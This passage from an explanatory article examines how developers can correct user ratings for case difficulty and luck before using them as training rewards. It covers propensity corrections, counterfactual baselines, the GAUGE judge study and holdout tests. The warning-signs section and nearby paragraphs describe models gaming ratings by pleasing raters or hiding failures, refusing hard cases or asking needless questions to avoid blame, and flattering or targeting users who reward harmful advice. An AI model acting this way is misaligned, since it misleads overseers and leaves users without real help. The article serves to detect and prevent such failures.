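In the running example, the careful style stays ahead under any hidden factor with Λ below 1.75. Nobody knows how careful answers would have done in the 20 hard cases that got quick answers. Careful answers succeeded in half of the other hard cases, so with Λ = 1.75 their lowest possible success rate in these 20 is 0.5/1.75, or 29 per cent. Under the most pessimistic assumption for careful answers and the most optimistic one for quick answers in all four groups, both styles succeed 65 per cent of the time.

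Whether 1.75 is reassuring depends on what hidden factors there might be. In hard cases, where 80 per cent of answers are careful, a factor of that size would lower the share to 70 per cent for some users or raise it to 88 per cent for others. A crude label such as "hard" could easily hide a difference that large. But the calculation also assumes that the hidden factor affects the result as strongly as is consistent with the data. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), which describes a use case at Booking.com, explains how analysts can vary the strength of the factor's effect on both the choice and the result.

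A good way to judge how strong a hidden confounder would have to be is to compare it with the recorded ones. *The Language of Approval* (2025) did this in a study of which features of a post win approval online. To cancel most of the effects it found, a hidden confounder would have had to explain more than 13 per cent of the remaining variation. The strongest recorded confounder, the author's average score on other posts, explained 12 per cent, so a hidden one of the same strength would not quite cancel those effects.

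### Luck in training

Luck averages out in training updates too. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, one rated answer changes the model's parameters θ in proportion to

$$g=(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The last part is the direction that makes answer *y* more likely, and *b* is a baseline such as the average rating. Suppose the rating is *q*(*x*, *y*) + ℓ, where *q* is the average rating for that answer to that request and ℓ is luck. If ℓ averages zero whichever answer the assistant gave, it does not change the average update.

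The price is noise. In the example, with styles chosen at random and an equal mix of hard and easy cases, careful answers succeed 70 per cent of the time and quick ones 55 per cent. The variances of their ratings are about 1.31 and 1.55, so the number needed per style is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1.31+1.55)}{0.375^2}\approx 160$$

Chance accounts for about four-fifths of the variance for careful answers and three-quarters for quick ones. The rest comes from the mix of hard and easy cases. Comparing careful and quick answers within each level of difficulty removes that part and reduces the requirement to about 124.

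A developer can remove much more by replacing the actual outcome with its predicted probability. In the example, the new rating is

$$\tilde r=4.5\,\hat p(x,y)+2.0\,\big(1-\hat p(x,y)\big)$$

where *p̂* is the estimated chance of success. Every careful answer to a hard request now gets 3.25 stars, whether or not the traveller made the flight. With exact probabilities, about 36 cases of each style would be enough, even without separating hard cases from easy ones. Estimating *p̂* takes data as well, so the method pays off when outcomes are much more plentiful than ratings. An airline has records of millions of connections that nobody rated.

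The prediction, *p̂*, has to depend on both the request and the answer. If it used only the request's difficulty, careful and quick answers to the same request would get identical ratings, so care would earn no credit. If it used only the answer's style, it would repeat the original error by giving careful answers a 58 per cent chance of success and quick ones 70 per cent. It is also safer to calculate *p̂* from facts such as the airport, the month and the minutes between flights than from the wording of the advice. Otherwise, the assistant may learn to imitate the wording of advice that works. Poor calibration shows that the prediction is failing. For example, if trips with a predicted 70 per cent chance succeed only half the time for one style, the prediction is favouring that style.

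When the developer knows afterwards what the luck was, it can go into the baseline instead. This is the counterfactual credit assignment of Mesnard and colleagues, whose example was Alice and her talented teammate:

$$g=\big(r-b(x,\phi)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \phi\ \text{independent of}\ y\ \text{given}\ x$$

φ is whatever the developer learned later, such as whether there was a storm. Suppose half of hard trips meet one. Careful answers succeed in 20 per cent of stormy trips and 80 per cent of calm ones, while quick answers succeed in 10 and 50 per cent. If the assistant uses both styles equally, the average rating is 3.0 overall, 2.375 in storms and 3.625 in calm weather. With the ordinary baseline, a careful answer that fails in a storm scores 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0. With the storm in the baseline it scores only −0.375, and a failure in calm weather scores −1.625.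 On average, a careful answer to a hard request still scores 0.25 above the baseline either way, so the style keeps its credit.

A developer can test whether φ is independent of the answer by predicting the style from the request alone, then from the request and φ together. If adding φ improves the prediction, φ contains information about the answer and the developer shouldn't use it.

Luck stops averaging out when a developer trains only on successes. Some methods do this by training a model to imitate whatever preceded a high score, then asking it for a high score. Fine-tuning on conversations with a thumbs up is a simple version. Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba showed in 2022 that such methods can fail when results depend on chance, because they treat a lucky result as one the model can reliably reproduce.

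Suppose a safe connection always earns four stars. A tight connection gets the traveller home early three times in ten and earns five stars, but otherwise it leaves them stranded and earns one. The tight connection averages 2.2 stars, yet every five-star rating in the data comes from one, so a model trained to produce five-star answers will recommend it every time. More data won't help, because the five-star examples will still all be tight connections that the traveller happened to make.

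Paster and colleagues correct for luck by labelling each example with the average result of similar behaviour instead of its own result. The tight connection would then be labelled 2.2 stars even on the days it worked, and a model asked for the best available score would choose the safe connection. For this to work, the developer must judge similarity by what the assistant did and the situation it faced. If the developer groups trips by whether there was a storm, the labels will again reflect luck.

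## Testing whether the corrected ratings can be trusted

Every correction depends on estimates or assumptions that may be wrong, such as the estimated propensities or the assumption that users who don't leave ratings feel the same way as those who do. Collecting more ratings of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. The developer needs a record of success that doesn't come from raters, such as the airline's list of who boarded. Comparing the corrected ratings with that record before training shows whether the correction worked, and checking the record again after training shows whether the model improved.

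### The satisfaction–success gap

The simplest comparison is the *satisfaction–success gap*, the share of interactions rated satisfactory in which the task had in fact failed. It means little without the base rate, which is the share of all interactions that failed:

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{failed}\mid\text{rated satisfactory}),\qquad \text{relative risk}=\frac{\text{gap}}{P(\text{failed})}$$

If the relative risk is 0, every satisfied rating followed a success. If it is 1, knowing that a user was satisfied doesn't help predict whether the task succeeded.

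*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a paper by three Amazon researchers, measured this gap for customer-service agents. Companies often choose between versions of an agent by having one language model play the customers and another score the conversations. The paper tested this practice on 25 agents, built from models by six developers, and about 3,700 transcripts. The agents handled requests for a simulated shop and airline. Success depended mainly on whether the shop's or airline's database ended up in the right state, which software could check.

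A panel of three people also rated 150 transcripts without knowing which tasks had succeeded. They gave 40 transcripts a satisfaction rating of at least 5 out of 7, and the task had failed in 23 of those. The failure rate among the other 110 was the same. The panel members agreed well with one another, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Their ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness were no better at separating successes from failures.

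Bodhwani and colleagues compared the panel with two kinds of language-model judge. One saw only the conversation and rated it as a shopper might. The other also saw the task and the agent's tool calls.

| Judge | Transcripts | Failures among those accepted | Failures overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three people | Panel's 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model that saw only the conversation | Full set | 32.7% | 40.2% |
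| Model that saw the task and tool calls | Full set | 20.0% | 40.2% |
| Model that saw the task and tool calls | Panel's 150 | 47.6% | 57.3% |

On the same 150 transcripts, the informed judge did better than the panel by about 10 percentage points. The headline figures, 57.5 per cent for the panel and 20.0 per cent for the informed judge, are not directly comparable because the panel's sample contained more failures. Seeing the task and tool calls probably helps, but by less than the difference between those figures.

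One version of the agent helps explain the panel's mistakes. The researchers deliberately limited it by stopping it after six steps. It completed no tasks, yet the panel gave it an average score of 4.64 out of 7, the second highest among twelve versions. Each of its messages looked helpful, and the conversation ended before anything could visibly go wrong.

The panel only read transcripts and didn't experience the outcomes. A real customer would eventually notice that no refund had arrived. The study therefore shows what raters miss, but not how experiencing an outcome biases their ratings. Measuring that bias requires an outcome-swap test.

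A small gap doesn't prove that ratings are sound, either. In the careful-and-quick example, every user gives 2.0 stars after a failure, so no failure gets a satisfied rating and the gap is zero. The raw averages still favour the worse style because of case difficulty.

### Choosing between similar models

The informed judge ranked the 25 agents in almost the same order as their success records, with a correlation of 0.94. But developers usually choose between versions that are about equally good. Among the 87 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge ranked the worse agent higher in 27, or 31 per cent. It did so in about 1 per cent of the pairs that differed by more.

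The 31 per cent figure is uncertain. Many of the pairs involve the same few models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 per cent to the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. The agents' measured success rates also had standard errors of 3 to 6 points, so in some pairs the "worse" agent may not have been worse.

Averaging the scores of four judges left the error rate unchanged at 31 per cent, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. Refusing to choose when two scores were too close cut the error rate to about 15 per cent on the remaining pairs, but left more than half of the close pairs undecided. A developer has to measure success directly for the undecided pairs.

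Real users' ratings follow a similar pattern. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compared voice assistants on tasks with checkable steps and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's average progress and its users' average satisfaction. But a model that completed 64.1 per cent of the steps scored 4.27 out of 6 for satisfaction, lower than the 4.43 scored by a model that completed 61.2 per cent. Averaging over many conversations cancels much of the luck and personal taste in single ratings, so ratings can rank very different models well even though a single rating is weak evidence of how one conversation went.

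### Satisfaction inferred by readers and from behaviour

When few users leave ratings, a developer may ask other people to read the transcripts and guess how satisfied the users were. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an Alexa assistant for cooking and DIY. Three readers rated 100 conversations. Their ratings agreed fairly well with one another (a correlation of 0.70) but poorly with the users' own ratings (0.24), so the agreement among readers was not evidence that they had understood the users. The readers were also stricter, giving an average of 2.7 out of 5 compared with the users' 3.4.

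Another approach is to infer satisfaction from what users do. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Its system, STaRS, uses a language model to interpret how long someone looked at the summary, which links they opened and whether they searched again. A long visit to a linked page, for example, could mean that the summary left a question unanswered or that it made the reader curious about something new. STaRS uses the page's content to estimate which is more likely.

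On search-engine logs, STaRS's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with users' own ratings, compared with 0.41 for the best older method. In a laboratory study with 31 people, STaRS's correlation was 0.42. These users rated the summary during the search, so later luck couldn't affect their ratings, but they also couldn't account for errors they discovered later. Even if STaRS had predicted the ratings perfectly, it would have missed every error the users missed when they gave them.

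*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) predicts ratings from how a conversation unfolds instead of from its wording. The method, TRACE, turns each message into a point in a space where messages with similar meanings lie close together. It then measures features such as how far the conversation drifts from the user's goal, how much the assistant repeats itself and how long the pauses are. Using only these measurements, TRACE picked the higher-rated of two conversations 68 per cent of the time. A language model that read the full text was right 70 per cent of the time, and combining the two raised this to 80 per cent.

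The standard here was again the participants' own satisfaction ratings. Those ratings can reflect results visible in the conversation, as when the assistant named the wrong television episode, but not what happened afterwards. TRACE could help a developer notice frustrated users, but if used as a reward, it might teach an assistant to reword its apologies so that it seems less repetitive.

### Checking the record of success

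A record of success can also be wrong. Li and colleagues found that in 11 per cent of the runs where agents lost points, the agent had stopped because the user asked it to. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) originally counted its travel tasks as complete only if the user made a choice, although some users wanted to compare more options or decide later. Before trusting a record, a developer should compare a sample of its failures with what the users asked for.

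Requests without a single right answer need several smaller checks. *EverydayBench* (2026) divides each request into an average of 7.6 conditions that any acceptable result must meet. If an agent recommends flats to rent, every monthly cost must be within the limit and every quoted rent must appear on the property's own page, so different recommendations can all pass. For a travel assistant, the conditions might be that the flight exists, the connection meets the airport's minimum time and the price is within budget.

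### A randomised holdout

To test a correction for difficulty, the developer can randomise the style of answer for a small share of requests and exclude the results from both the correction and the training. The estimate from this *holdout* should match the corrected estimate to within sampling error.

In the running example, careful answers score 0.30 stars lower than the alternative in the raw ratings but 0.375 stars higher after correction. If everyone in the holdout rates, 160 ratings of each style give an estimate of the difference with a margin of error of about 0.26 stars, which is small enough to show that the raw ratings are wrong. Reducing the margin to 0.1 stars takes about 1,100 ratings of each style. The developer should also compare success rates in the holdout, because if raters miss the same failures in both sets of data, the two estimates would agree but both be wrong.

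A correction can also work only for the people whose data were used to fit it. Bodhwani and colleagues adjusted their judge's scores for the type of simulated customer, which raised the correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit the adjustment. On customer types left out of the fitting, the correlation was 0.68, worse than with no adjustment. A developer should therefore fit the correction with whole groups of users, airports or months left out in turn, and check that it works on each group left out.

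After training, a random share of users should keep the old model so that the developer can compare the two versions' success rates. Answering everything carefully would raise the success rate from 64 to 70 per cent, and detecting that rise takes about 960 cases with each version. Higher ratings alone aren't enough to show that the new model is better. OpenAI got favourable A/B test results for a GPT-4o update that it later rolled back.

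Both groups also need to see the same description of the product. If a company announces a "smarter" version to only one group, the announcement will account for part of the difference in ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people one of six language models and described it either accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Those who expected a better model began with a higher opinion of it, and after three tasks the difference had narrowed but not disappeared. The description had no effect on the quality of their work. How much people changed their minds depended on whether the model met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, but their performance on the tasks didn't predict the change.

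### Following up a sample

Some results take days or weeks to appear, so the developer should randomly sample conversations as they end, before anyone knows the outcome, and find out later what happened. Company records are the best source where they exist. Otherwise the developer can ask users factual questions, such as whether they caught their flight.

People who reply may differ from those who don't. The cooking assistant asked for a rating every time, but only about 17 per cent of conversations received one, mostly 1s and 5s. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and only 37.1 per cent completed a second survey about a year later. The study used a statistical correction for people who dropped out, but any such correction relies on assumptions about them.

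Suppose 37.1 per cent of a sample of a travel assistant's users reply, and 70 per cent of those who reply caught their flights. The true success rate could be anywhere from 26 per cent, if everyone else missed their flights, to 89 per cent, if everyone else caught them. If 90 per cent replied and the same share of them caught their flights, the range would shrink to between 63 and 73 per cent. Repeatedly reminding a few hundred people is therefore more useful than sending one message to everybody.

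The sample must include people who have stopped using the product. A survey that appears only inside the app would miss a traveller who deleted the app after spending a night at the airport. The companion study kept 108 people who no longer used chatbots.

### Checks within levels of difficulty

A reward model can appear to predict success when it has only learned which requests are easy. In the running example, a model that gave every easy request a high score and every hard request a low score, whatever the answer, would score a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 70 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. This is because three-quarters of the failures are hard cases. Within either the hard or the easy cases, the figure would be 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

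The developer should therefore calculate the satisfaction–success gap and the reward model's accuracy separately for each level of difficulty, because a combined figure can hide large differences. In *GAUGE*, 32.7 per cent of the conversations that satisfied the judge shown only the conversation had failed, but the rate was 24 per cent for shop conversations and 62 per cent for airline ones.

At each level of difficulty, the style with the higher corrected ratings also has to succeed more often. If careful answers earn higher ratings in hard cases but succeed no more often, users may just like the careful manner. The developer then has to decide whether that manner is worth rewarding.

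### Warning signs during training

Ratings and success can diverge during training, so the developer should track both on a fixed set of requests, along with how often the model refuses or asks questions.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings rise while success stays flat | The model is learning to please raters or hide failures | Go back to the last version that improved on both, lower the weight on ratings, and let the judge see the records |
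| More refusals on hard cases | A refusal costs the model less than a failed attempt, or drops out of the data | Count every request, and score a needless refusal as a failure |
| More clarifying questions on hard cases | The model avoids blame by leaving risky work undone | Reward the result of the whole conversation, not each message |
| Gains confined to one group of users | That group rates more often, or likes something that doesn't help others | Weight groups by their share of users, and block releases that lower any group's success |

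Task success can also stay flat for harmless reasons. The model may already succeed at nearly every task, or users may value something the record doesn't measure, such as a friendlier tone. Reading the conversations whose ratings rose most should show which explanation is right. If the model has become more pleasing but less substantive, one possible remedy, which Han and colleagues suggest but haven't yet tested, is to reward predicted heart reactions only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness. They added the two scores together, which lets enough warmth make up for a less helpful answer.

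Clarifying questions are harder to judge because some are necessary. A simple count doesn't distinguish the necessary ones from those that Jackson and colleagues found Cursor's model asking to avoid risky edits. In Li and colleagues' tests with simulated users, only 24 per cent of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Forcing one agent to ask before acting didn't raise its completion rate. On tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay, it lowered the rate from 58 to 47 per cent when the original instructions were already complete, because the simulated user's answers added new constraints. Penalising every question would discourage the useful ones too, so a developer should measure how often questions ask for missing information and how often the work gets done afterwards.

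An overall average can hide a gain confined to one group. Meta's extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so the rise was weak evidence of any improvement for people who wanted help with a spreadsheet. Groups can also give different ratings for reasons unrelated to success. In *GAUGE*, agents succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical simulated customers, but average satisfaction differed between the two types by 1.2 points out of 7. Splitting users by age or country may not be enough, since the model in Williams and colleagues' simulations singled out the 2 per cent of users who rewarded harmful advice. Developers also need to check whether the model behaves differently towards users who seem vulnerable or easily led.

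### When nobody can verify success

No database records whether someone was right to leave a job or a partner, and whether they followed the advice is a poor measure of whether it was good. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. Yet the advice improved their longer-term well-being no more than a casual conversation did.

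The trial is a good model for developers. Random assignment made the groups comparable, and luck tends to average out between them, so the researchers didn't need to establish whether any one piece of advice was right. The comparison group is essential because people often seek advice when things are at their worst and might feel better later anyway. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up came after two weeks. That may be long enough to judge advice about sleep, but advice about changing careers takes much longer to judge.

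Trials are too slow to test every version of a model, so experts can grade the assistant's conduct between trials. But asking experts which answer they prefer overall could reward a more flattering model. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts preferred advice from language models to the top-voted answers on Reddit, and preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. It is safer to ask narrower questions, such as whether the assistant asked if anyone was in danger, got its facts right, considered the other person's side and left the decision to the user.

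Until a trial or such a panel shows that the personal advice is good, a developer should use ratings of it only to judge qualities users can assess immediately, such as clarity and tone.
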